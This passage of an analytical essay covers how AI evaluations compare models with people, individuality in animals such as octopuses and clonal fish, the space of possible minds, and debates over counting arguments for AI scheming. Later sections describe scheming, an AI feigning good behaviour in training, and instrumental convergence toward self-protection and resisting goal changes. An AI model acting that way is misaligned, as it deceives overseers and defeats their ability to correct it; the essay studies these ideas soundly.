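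The researchers found signs of this in real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models did worse, because a short interaction had made people overconfident about the largest models, which at the time included GPT-4. People may also fail to notice the mistakes that should correct their confidence. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) describes participants who disagreed with an AI's answer and then doubted their own judgement or found a reason to justify the answer.

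Researchers can also misjudge how far a result generalizes. Some now use language models in place of human participants, and check the method by comparing a model's answers with people's in a known experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a close match can lead researchers to expect the model to behave like people in related experiments too. The model may have matched only because its training data included the text of the original experiment.

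A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less evidence that people penalise mistakes on easy tasks. In it, 577 Americans watched an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool themselves, earning $0.50 for each success.

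Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They averaged $0.23 when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 when it had failed on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a questionnaire, however, participants' general expectations of AI fell more after the simple failures.

Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger difference, and suggest that seeing the pattern in a tool's failures is what matters to users. Their participants watched the diagrams grow steadily simpler or more complex, so a run of failures at one end was easy to notice. Someone who worked out that the tool was bad at simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the others, and their average bid would hardly change. The result is also compatible with the mathematics study, where failures on easy problems had only a modest extra effect. The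 sample was large enough to detect a difference of about $0.05 reliably, but could easily have missed one of a cent or two.

### Failing for the wrong reason

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf separate performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student can pass by cheating or fail because of nerves. They argue that researchers are quick to suspect that a language model passed a test without being competent, but seldom consider that a model might have failed despite being competent.

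They call this second mistake "auxiliary oversight". It means taking a failure as proof that a system lacks an ability when something else caused the failure. In one of their examples, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. Models often score better with the second method. Explaining which sentence is correct is an additional skill, and many people who speak grammatically are bad at it.

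The comparison with humans may also be unequal. In one study, people beat language models at handling clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A model may also need more computation to reach the right answer. One experimental model was given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars to make lamps, and had to work out whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It ranked the wrong answer higher after a few internal processing steps and the right one higher after more.

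It can be hard to tell whether a model fails a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because of something else. Language models can match people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but in one study they did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which the models were bad at. A sceptic could answer that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle. Without some independent check, a model's defenders could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf would check whether the failure comes from the parts of the model that normally solve the task.

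GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score raises the same question. It scored 62.7%, but 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If managing context is a side issue, Astra can solve nearly all of the puzzles, but if it is part of the task, as remembering earlier moves is for a human player, the lower score is fairer. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure for comparing models.

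The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", applies to successes. It means dismissing a system's ability because it doesn't work the way a human's does. An ability should instead be judged by how widely the system's method works. A model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method. If it has memorised a huge table of sums, it can't really add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

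This bias has been compared with what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how good humans are at it. For example, the adults who took the school mathematics test got about a third of the problems wrong, yet someone might say that a system that gets 18% of them wrong doesn't understand mathematics, because a person who understood it would get them right.

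### When the human comparison is the useful one

One objection is that human thought is the proper standard for language models, because they learn from human writing and humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human thought. They would use human abilities as a first list of what to look for and revise it as researchers learn how the models work, but they would count a model as having an ability even if it didn't match the human version.

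Users have a more practical reason to compare AI systems with people, since they often have to choose between the two. The participants in the Morgan experiment needed to know that people solved 78% of the blue problems and the AI 66% to decide who should do them. Knowing why the AI failed would not have changed their choice. Users also have to predict where a system will fail, and most will do so from what they know about people. Vafa and colleagues define the best model as the one about which people can make the most reliable inferences. A developer who accepts this definition might fix mistakes on easy tasks first, even if fixing other mistakes would raise the average score more.

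But a system can be predictable without being like a human. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet is predictable. They also point out that a system with the same knowledge as its user may add little to what the user could do alone. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour, because it could build human limits into them and keep them from discovering things that people don't notice or have no present use for.

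The right comparison therefore depends on the decision being made. A parent who wants advice on car seats today can reasonably judge Dewey by whether it answers the question. Someone deciding whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs to know what it could do with better tools, more computation or a clearer prompt. They would be unwise to feel reassured because it failed at something easy.

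## How much do animals of one species differ from each other, and from us?

People can observe animals instead of imagining them, so animals offer a check on two assumptions about non-human minds: that the members of an unfamiliar species are much alike, and that their minds differ from ours only in degree. Biologists long made something like the first assumption. The psychologist Jennifer Mather recalls in *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before* that researchers in the second half of the twentieth century concentrated on what was typical of a species and mostly treated variation among individuals as noise.

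### Bold and timid octopuses

*Personalities of Octopuses (Octopus rubescens)* (Mather and Anderson, 1993) reported large differences between individuals of an animal few people would have credited with a character. Mather and Anderson tested 44 small octopuses in three everyday situations. They opened the lid of the aquarium, touched the animal with a test-tube brush, and gave it a live crab. They recorded nineteen common responses and used factor analysis to find which ones tended to go together. Three dimensions, which they called activity, reactivity and avoidance, accounted for 45% of the variance. That figure describes how neatly the responses group together, not how much the octopuses differed.

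They noticed that the three dimensions resemble those of human personality, and suggested that very distantly related animals might vary in similar ways. That may be right, but people chose the situations and named the results. An octopus might also differ from its neighbours in ways that no human thought to score.

In a later study, *Early temperamental traits in an octopus (Octopus bimaculoides)*, Sinn, Perrin and colleagues (2001) followed 37 young octopuses of another species and found four dimensions of temperament, not three. According to Mather, later work on a small squid found that traits depended on the situation, so an animal that was active under threat was not necessarily active when feeding.

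*Video playback demonstrates episodic personality in the gloomy octopus* (Pronk et al., 2010) describes differences between individual octopuses that did not last. The researchers caught 31 wild octopuses around Sydney and showed them videos of a crab, a jar and another octopus on three days spread over about ten. Within a day, an octopus that responded strongly to one video tended to respond strongly to the others. The octopuses' ranking changed across days, so an animal that was bold in one session could be timid in the next. The researchers called this "episodic personality".

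The distinction matters less to a visitor than to a psychologist. A visitor who met ten gloomy octopuses in one afternoon would find them varied, even if each might have changed a week later. But the visitor would be wrong to conclude that the species has a bold type and a timid type.

### How much of behaviour belongs to the individual?

Biologists measure how lasting such differences are with a quantity called repeatability. Let σ² be the variance between the averages of different individuals, and ν² the variance of each individual's behaviour around its own average. Then

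repeatability = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Repeatability is the share of the total variation in a behaviour that comes from differences between individuals. It is near 1 if each animal always acts the same way and differs from the rest, and 0 if knowing which animal it is doesn't help an observer predict its behaviour.

*The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species, leaving out domesticated and zoo animals. The average repeatability was 0.37, meaning that consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 37% of the variation in behaviour. Aggression was among the most repeatable behaviours, in studies that included crickets, cockroaches, sticklebacks and geese. Real animals of one species therefore differ fairly reliably in aggression, the trait that screenwriters give to every member of a warrior species. A female's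 preference for one kind of mate over another was among the least repeatable behaviours.

Bell and colleagues also found little support for the popular idea that invertebrates behave more rigidly than vertebrates. However, 475 of their 759 estimates were of courtship or mate preference, and the comparison between vertebrates and invertebrates changed when they excluded either behavior.

With an average of 0.37, a single observation is a weak guide to how two animals differ. If someone watches two animals once each and notes which is more aggressive, the same animal will be the more aggressive on a second occasion about 62% of the time, assuming both kinds of variation follow bell curves. If the observer instead compares averages over ten occasions with averages over another ten, the order will hold about 83% of the time. Individuals in these species do differ consistently, but an observer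 on a short visit would mostly miss those differences.

Newer field studies are consistent with this. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports on 118 estuarine crocodiles monitored over ten years. Differences between individuals explained 37% of the variation in how far they moved each day but only 13% of the variation in how sociable they were. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports that five of ten behaviours were repeatable, most of them weakly. Differences between individuals explained 14% of the variation in aggression, and the social situation explained 27%.

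Psychologists and biologists disagree about whether these differences should be called "personality". In *Demystifying animal ‘personality’ (or not)*, Roche, Careau and Binning describe an intense controversy over the field's inconsistent terms and methods and its weak theoretical framework. Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, are sympathetic to the field but share some of these worries. Researchers commonly sort behaviour into boldness, exploration, activity, aggression and sociability, and Laskowski, Chang and colleagues warn that these categories began as a working tool but have come to be treated as a theory. A researcher may call a fish timid if it is slow to leave its shelter, for example, but nobody knows whether a slow exit and a short swim in an open tank express the same trait. They also mention several recent retractions in the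 field.

The choice of test matters too. *Bridging human and animal personality* reports results from five behavioural tests on laboratory animals. Overall repeatability ranged from about zero for the open-field test, in which an animal explores an empty arena, to 0.36 for a new test designed for the purpose.

Repeatability is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how widely individuals differ. If the individuals' averages have a standard deviation of 1 and each individual varies around its own average by 1.3, repeatability is 0.37. It is also 0.37 if the two figures are 0.1 and 0.13, but individuals in that species are nearly the same, as on a planet of hats. The research shows that animals of many species are not interchangeable, but not that octopuses or crickets vary as much as people do, since that would require a common scale.

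### Identical fish

Animals of one species may differ in character because they inherit different genes and lead different lives. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tried to remove both causes. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female species descended from a single cross between two other fish species. A female needs a male of a related species to start her eggs developing, but her daughters are her clones.

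The researchers put some newborn fish straight into separate compartments, divided by a sponge that let water and smells through but blocked the view. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in a group of four before being separated. The researchers kept the temperature, food and tanks as similar as they could. At seven weeks, each of the 94 surviving fish went into an open arena four times, on alternate days, and a camera tracked how far it swam in five minutes.

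About 30% of the variation in the isolated fish's behavior was between individuals. If only genes and surroundings shaped behavior, these fish should have behaved alike, apart from day-to-day fluctuations. Living in a group made no detectable difference. The total variation was also close to what the researchers had seen in one of the parent species, which reproduces sexually.

After commenters on the website PubPeer alerted the team to an error, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish. In the corrected data, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results stood.

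Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, separated 26 newborn mollies to find out when the differences begin, and photographed each one every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks. The fish already differed on their first day. Repeatability was 0.65 for hourly swimming speed, though this isn't comparable with the 0.37 above, because measurements an hour apart agree better than those taken days or months apart. The differences then grew, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth.

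Nobody knows what causes these differences. Possible causes include chance events in the developing embryo, differences in which genes are switched on, and something about the mother's body, although the researchers found no sign that fish with the same mother behaved alike. They also could not rule out slightly different experiences in the hours between birth and transfer to their tanks. A small difference might then grow. For example, a fish that swims a little more finds more food, and may become more active as a result.

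The differences extend beyond swimming to reproduction. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) counted 2,522 offspring from 152 broods and found that clones differed consistently in offspring size and brood size.

Bierbach and Wolf took part in all three fish studies, so results from other animals are a useful check. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* reports substantial individuality in genetically identical fruit flies, and mentions that even how full the food vials are might contribute. But genes also matter. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026) compared highly inbred crickets with outbred ones in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, and found roughly three times as much variance between individuals in the outbred crickets. This suggests that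 about a third of the usual variance remains when the genes are nearly uniform. *The behaviour–performance continuum* cites an estimate that inherited genetic differences account for 52% of animal personality variation, which would leave about half to other causes.

The mollies seemed to lose less variation than the crickets, but the researchers didn't raise clonal and sexual fish side by side, so that comparison is weak. *Born This Way* suggests running the experiment properly, with mollies and their parent species. In the meantime, the safest conclusion is that genetic uniformity narrows the spread without closing it, at least in animals that have to grow. (Copies of an AI model start out identical in a way that no two fish do.)

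### Local customs

Groups within a species can differ from each other, just as individuals do, so anyone who has met only one group could misjudge the species. *Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making* found that differences between guppy shoals accounted for about two thirds of the variation in swimming speed across tests. Those differences might simply reflect which fish were in each shoal. They would be a tradition only if newcomers learned them.

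The best-known evidence for animal traditions comes from chimpanzees. *Cultures in chimpanzees* (Andrew Whiten and colleagues, 1999) pooled 151 years of observation from seven long-term field sites in Africa and identified 39 behaviours that were common in some communities and absent from others, with no obvious explanation in the local environment. Some West African chimpanzees crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers, while others have nuts and suitable stones but never do. In some communities, two chimpanzees grooming each other clasp hands overhead.

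Whiten and colleagues reached their list by elimination, so a critic can always propose an environmental or genetic difference that they overlooked. That objection is weaker for sperm whales. Females and their young live in stable units and exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2003 Luke Rendell and Hal Whitehead grouped units in the Pacific into a handful of clans with different repertoires of codas. Different clans use the same waters, so habitat can't easily explain the differences. Nobody can raise a sperm whale in another clan to see which dialect it learns, so researchers have to infer learning from the pattern of differences and from how whales associate.

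A biologist who had watched only one community of chimpanzees, and seen them crack nuts, might have concluded that all chimpanzees crack nuts. A starship crew that lands once, in one place, could make the same mistake about the species it finds there.

### Other senses, other worlds

How much members of a species differ from each other is a separate question from how much they differ from us. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a species perceives it. His most famous example, from 1934, was a tick waiting on a twig. It drops when it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. The meadow's colours and the birds' song are not part of its world. Later biologists found that ticks also respond to other cues, including carbon dioxide, but this doesn't change the principle that an animal can act only on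 what its senses pick up.

People have an Umwelt too, though they seldom notice its limits. In *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, Slijepcevic (2020) stresses that human senses register only some of the available signals, and he objects to treating human-type intelligence as the minimum for a true observer. He also argues that bacteria are cognitive agents whose capacity to observe is not fundamentally different from ours. This is more an argument about definitions than a finding. Using the same term for both removes the human standard, but it does little to help distinguish a bacterium swimming towards sugar from an astronomer at a telescope.

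The electric sense of certain fish is a clearer example of an axis that humans lack. African elephantfish and South American knifefish produce weak electric discharges, and receptors in their skin detect how nearby objects distort the field. Some knifefish also change the frequency of their discharge when a neighbour's is close enough to interfere with it, a problem with no close equivalent in human vision or touch. Biologists can record the discharges and the receptors' responses, and can train fish to tell objects apart in the dark. They cannot record whether the fish experiences anything, or whether any such experience is more like seeing, more like touching, or like neither. Saying that the fish "sees with electricity" treats the sense as a version of human vision.

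Echolocation, the usual example of an alien sense, is a less clear one because it is partly a much stronger version of a human ability. A bat calls and judges distance from the delay of the echo, far more accurately than we can. But some blind people click their tongues and locate objects by the echoes, so humans vary on this trait.

An octopus's nervous system is arranged differently from ours. About two thirds of its neurons are in its arms, which are largely under local control, and Mather notes that a detached arm can walk. We can be much less certain of what these observations imply about the octopus's mind, as her own work on play shows. She and Anderson gave eight octopuses a floating pill bottle, and two of them repeatedly blew it away with a jet of water and waited for the current to bring it back. Mather suggested that they didn't use their arms because the brain might not monitor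 the arms closely enough for play. But another team later saw octopuses pass plastic blocks from arm to arm in a playful way, which counts against that explanation.

Popular writers sometimes say the octopus has nine brains, one for each arm and one in the middle. Mather prefers to describe a single, simple consciousness that combines perception, memory and motivation. The neuron counts are consistent with either description. Humans vary in how dexterous they are and how aware they are of what their hands are doing, but no combination of those traits produces an arm that controls much of its own behavior.

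It isn't even clear how many minds a swarm of honeybees has. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect holes in trees, then return and dance on the surface of the swarm, dancing longer for better sites. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites themselves and may dance too. Thomas Seeley and his colleagues showed that the choice depends on a quorum. Once enough scouts are at one site together, they return and prepare the swarm to leave. The swarm usually picks the best site it finds, even though few scouts need to have compared the sites.

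Researchers can count the dances and offer the bees nest boxes of different quality. Whether the colony "decides" as a person does is a matter of interpretation, and Seeley has compared a swarm to a brain. Human committees and markets also reach results that no member worked out alone, so the process is less foreign to human groups than to individual people. But if the colony is the thing with a mind, the relevant differences are between colonies, and similar worker bees are no more evidence of uniform minds than similar neurons are.

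### Where uniformity and likeness are real

Some animals do fit the "planet of hats" pattern in certain respects. Giant pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo, whereas human diets range from seal meat to lentils. In some turtle ants, soldiers have disc-shaped heads that plug the nest entrance, and a soldier's body limits what else it can do. No human occupation is fixed by anatomy in this way. Human communities also differ from one another in language, religion and dress far more than chimpanzee communities differ in anything on Whiten's list. In each case, though, the uniformity is limited to a particular trait, and pandas that eat the same food may still differ in temperament.

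Likeness to us can also be real. In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. In 2004 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that the minds of crows and apes had also converged. New Caledonian crows make tools from twigs and leaves, and western scrub jays, also in the crow family, move their hidden food if another jay watched them hide it. Yet birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and a bird's forebrain lacks the layered cortex of an ape's. Similar problems, such as finding scattered food and keeping track of rivals, may have favoured similar abilities in crows and apes.

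This convergence is a good reason not to assume that a distant mind must be strange in every respect. It is weaker evidence about how crows think, because two animals can pass the same test by different means, and psychologists looked for these abilities in birds partly because they valued them in people. The common ancestor of birds and people also already had a brain, eyes and the ability to learn, and even octopuses and vertebrates inherited neurons from a shared ancestor. It is harder to say whether minds without such an inheritance, evolved or built, would converge.

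### One planet

All known life on Earth descends from a common ancestor, so the 98 species in the meta-analysis are not 98 independent trials. They can still disprove general claims, because that takes only one counterexample. Animals of the same species, or even with the same genes, don't always behave alike, and not every mind's senses are sharper or duller versions of human senses.

A shared origin is much less help in estimating how common traits are. Small samples tend to understate variety, and a sample of one shows none. If each independent origin of life counts as one draw, we cannot estimate from Earth alone how much minds differ from one origin to the next. An alien biologist who had studied only Earth would have the same problem.

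## How varied could minds be?

Some writers have asked what minds are possible. The philosopher Aaron Sloman named the subject in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The space even includes minds that could have evolved but never did, as Shanahan explained in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018).

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) summarises Sloman's view that the space of possible minds has many gaps, and is neither a smooth continuum nor a simple division into things with minds and things without. Sloman wanted researchers to compare systems on about fifteen properties, such as whether a mind works on one thing at a time or on many in parallel, and whether it can reprogram itself, model other minds or have motives about its own motives. People differ in how well they guess what others are thinking. But Sloman's list also includes minds with no connection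 to an outside environment. No person has such a mind, so someone who started from the differences between people would probably never think of it.

Later classifications stayed closer to the human standard. J. Storrs Hall sorted AIs into six types, from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman", all named for how their abilities compare with ours. Kevin Kelly's list of possible minds includes "guardian angels" and the Borg from *Star Trek*. Ball (2026) argues in *The Space of Possible Minds* that to imagine other minds, people must stop measuring them all against the human one, and hopes that AI will force people to take a wider view.

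### Are "AIs" a kind of thing?

In a 2008 essay on the design space of minds in general, Yudkowsky called it a trick question to ask what AIs will do. Humans share a brain architecture, so learning about some of them reveals a lot about the rest. But "AI" covers every possible artificial mind, and Yudkowsky compared the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He suggested that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a ...", since people and petunias both inherited ATP synthase, an enzyme their cells use to store energy.

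This is a direct objection to the planet of hats. If the members of a group have only their artificiality in common, there is no reason to expect them to share a temperament.

The petunia example is weaker than it seems. One reader replied that ATP synthase, which humans and petunias share, is only a building block, like the word "the", which appears in both *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu without making them similar. Conversely, two AI designs could have no parts in common and still behave alike.

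People who ask what AIs will do usually mean the ones that a few companies will build in the next several years, using similar methods. Those AIs could form a natural class even if all possible AIs don't. Similarly, possible vehicles include sledges and airships, but a mechanic who has learned to repair one petrol car can repair most others.

Yudkowsky supported his warning with the number of possible strings of a trillion bits, which is 2 to the trillionth power. A claim about every mind that such a string could specify has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of those minds has some trait has that many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

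This is good advice for anyone who thinks that every intelligent being must have a sense of humour, because one counterexample would refute the claim. But a large number of possible minds doesn't by itself make a counterexample likely. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so none of the vast number of possible trillion-bit programs can do it. A claim about most minds, or about the minds people are likely to meet, can also be true despite many exceptions.

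### Infinitely many minds

Yampolskiy tried to describe the space of possible minds formally. He assumes that a computer could run an accurate simulation of any mind, so each mind corresponds to a program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can also be read as a whole number. Every mind therefore has its own number, although most numbers don't encode a mind.

He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. If a mind's favourite number is *N*, one can copy it and change the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1. If knowing one different fact is enough to make a different mind, the copy is a new mind, and one can repeat the step forever. In another proof, he adds a delay after each step of a mind's computation, of one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on. Since every mind corresponds to a whole number, the set is countable, which means one could arrange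 all the minds in a single endless list.

The proof is sound on its assumptions, but it shows that a set can be infinite without being varied. The minds in the first proof differ only in their favourite number, so a planet inhabited by infinitely many of them would seem to a visitor like an extreme planet of hats.

The number of possible minds also depends on what makes two minds different. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, by his standard, a woman who learns the date of a battle becomes a new mind. A looser standard might count her and all her neighbours as one kind of mind.

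Yampolskiy also argues that humans could never fully understand some minds. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, and some minds have far more, so a person could not represent each state of such a mind separately. But people don't understand each other in that sense either, and they still predict one another well enough to live together. A mind could be too large for anyone to follow in detail and still have ordinary aims.

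He describes human minds as very homogeneous, and the differences between them as trivial compared with the whole space of possible minds. But any finite difference, including that between a placid person and a violent one, looks trivial compared with an infinite range.

### From "possible" to "likely"

To say what sort of mind to expect, one needs a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible mind or range of minds. Treating all minds as equally likely, the obvious choice, is mathematically impossible on Yampolskiy's endless list because probabilities have to add up to 1. If each mind had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, and if each had the same probability above zero, the total would be infinite.

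Some minds on the list must therefore be more likely than others, perhaps much more likely. Suppose the minds that differ only in their favourite number have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten then have a combined probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%, although infinitely many others remain possible.

The same is true of finite spaces. For example, 100 yes-or-no traits would allow 2¹⁰⁰ different minds, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The table compares three processes that might produce such minds, assuming that each trait is set independently.

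| How the process settles the traits | Minds it can produce | Average number of traits on which two minds differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each trait is equally likely to be yes or no | 2¹⁰⁰ | 50 |
| 90 traits are fixed, and the other 10 are equally likely to be yes or no | 2¹⁰, or 1,024 | 5 |
| Each trait has a 99% chance of going one particular way | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 2 |

In the last row, two minds differ on a given trait with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0198, so they differ on an average of 1.98 of the 100 traits. That process can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ minds, but the minds it produces are usually more alike than those from the process that can produce only 1,024.

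None of this makes the minds similar to human minds. A process could fix 90 traits at values no human has, and the minds it produced would be nearly identical to each other but very unlike ours.

Yampolskiy proposed a new field called "intellectology" and listed the distribution of minds as one of its questions. Yet he also expected the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge. Even if most possible minds are inhuman, the danger depends on which ones people actually build.

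### Counting arguments about AI goals

A counting argument is an inference that a feature is likely because most of the possibilities have it. The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith considered the argument that a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. If so, there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

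Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Their example is a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs (counting smaller numbers as four digits with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is about 430 million digits long. In the experiment they cite, the network saw only 992 problems in training. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right get almost everything else wrong, so if training picked one of them at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new problem correctly. By the counting argument, networks should memorise their examples and learn nothing general, but in practice they usually generalise.

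Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks not to generalise, so that they did well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks had internal settings close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5% on new examples. Ordinary training did not produce such networks, even though it included no instruction to avoid them.

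Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who describes the future as "either it happens or it doesn't" can give anything a probability of one half. They also doubt that an AI has a separate slot for its goal that training might fill with anything. In their view, a goal is mostly a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and training shapes the behaviour directly. They put the probability that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

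In the discussion below the essay, defenders replied that the parody should have counted the settings of a network's internal numbers. Many settings produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour corresponds to more settings than complicated behaviour does, so someone who counts settings will predict that networks generalise. One defender argued that the worry about goals remains, because an AI that understood its situation could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so its answers could not reveal the goal.

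A sceptical commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a much simpler system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. The program was too simple to detect that it was in training, so the result doesn't show what a more capable one would do.

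The parody shows that "more" doesn't by itself imply "likely". But it doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, which requires a positive reason to think that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope offer some reasons, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, but describe them only briefly.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that a working protein is far too improbable to have assembled by chance, but evolution produces new proteins by modifying old ones. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96% the same. Similarly, developers make new AI systems from existing ones and from data that mostly comes from people, so Gyges would ask which minds can be reached from those starting points, regardless of how many minds are possible.

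Gyges directs this criticism at Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who wrote that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only for someone imagining a random draw from a huge space. Gyges's inference seems too strong, because Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with an analogy to evolution, as even a hostile review, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reports. The analogy may be poor, and the reviewers complain that it gives them nothing to test, but it is a claim about what a selection process produces, which is the kind of claim Gyges asks for.

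*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in probability, to explain the underlying problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choosing the two endpoints at random gives 1/3.
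- Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord at right angles to the radius there, gives 1/2.
- Choosing a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

All three methods are random, and the question has no answer until someone chooses one. Similarly, "a random mind" means nothing until someone describes how the mind comes about.

A commenter objected that the choice of method hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any method. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Natural selection has given most such animals legs, though someone who knew only that fraction would expect them to be legless. The author conceded that counting is some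 evidence when little else is available, and the commenter agreed that most of the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

People can also mistake their own ignorance for variety. A forecaster who has no idea what goals a training method will produce may consider a hundred possibilities. This is uncertainty about the group's average (τ in the earlier model), and the spread within the group (σ) could still be very small. If one method produces every AI, they might all end up with the same goal, possibly one that nobody predicted.

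### What pushes minds together

Several arguments support the opposite view, that minds with separate origins will be alike. Some concern what minds can do, others how they do it, and others what they value.

Shared physics is a reason to expect similar bodies and some similar abilities. Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* argues that carbon is unusually good at forming the structures of life, so alien life is likely to use it too. Large animals that move around benefit from a streamlined body with matching left and right sides, and from having sense organs and a brain at the front, which first reaches what the animal is moving towards. This reasoning is plausible for animals that swim or walk, but it doesn't apply to an AI in a data centre, which doesn't move through its surroundings.

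Physics also limits how much computing power a built mind can have. Yampolskiy points out that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every possibility. Real minds have to take shortcuts and settle for answers that are good enough. An alien or an AI will therefore probably have some way of ignoring most of what it could think about, though it may not resemble human attention.

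Similar tasks can favour similar abilities, as with the crows and apes described earlier. The Conversation's *What do aliens look like* lists apes, whales, dolphins, dogs, parrots, crows and octopuses as animals that evolved fairly large brains, problem-solving and some tool use. But apes have taken tool use much further than the others, and only one species, humans, builds telescopes.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution is predictable enough for extraterrestrials resembling humans to have appeared on other Earth-like planets, according to the University of Cambridge. This makes it puzzling that we seem to be alone. The lack of visitors could also be evidence against his prediction, although such beings might exist but be too far away for us to notice.

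For AI, the most important argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means can serve very different goals. Yampolskiy summarises Steve Omohundro's version, in which intelligent machines will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from being changed. Suppose one AI's goal is to restore coral reefs and another's is to prove theorems. Both could use more money and computers, and neither would make much progress if someone switched it off.

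Instrumental convergence is compatible with a great variety of values. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and instrumental convergence holds that many of those goals would lead to similar intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. If that is right, an observer who saw many AIs gathering resources might take them for a planet of hats, all greedy by nature, when they shared only their methods and each wanted the resources for something different.

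It also applies to some goals more than others. An AI that wants only to finish sorting today's post gains little from a second data centre. Yampolskiy notes that a system could have no final goals at all. Even an ambitious AI might do better using the resources it already has if seizing more would start a fight.

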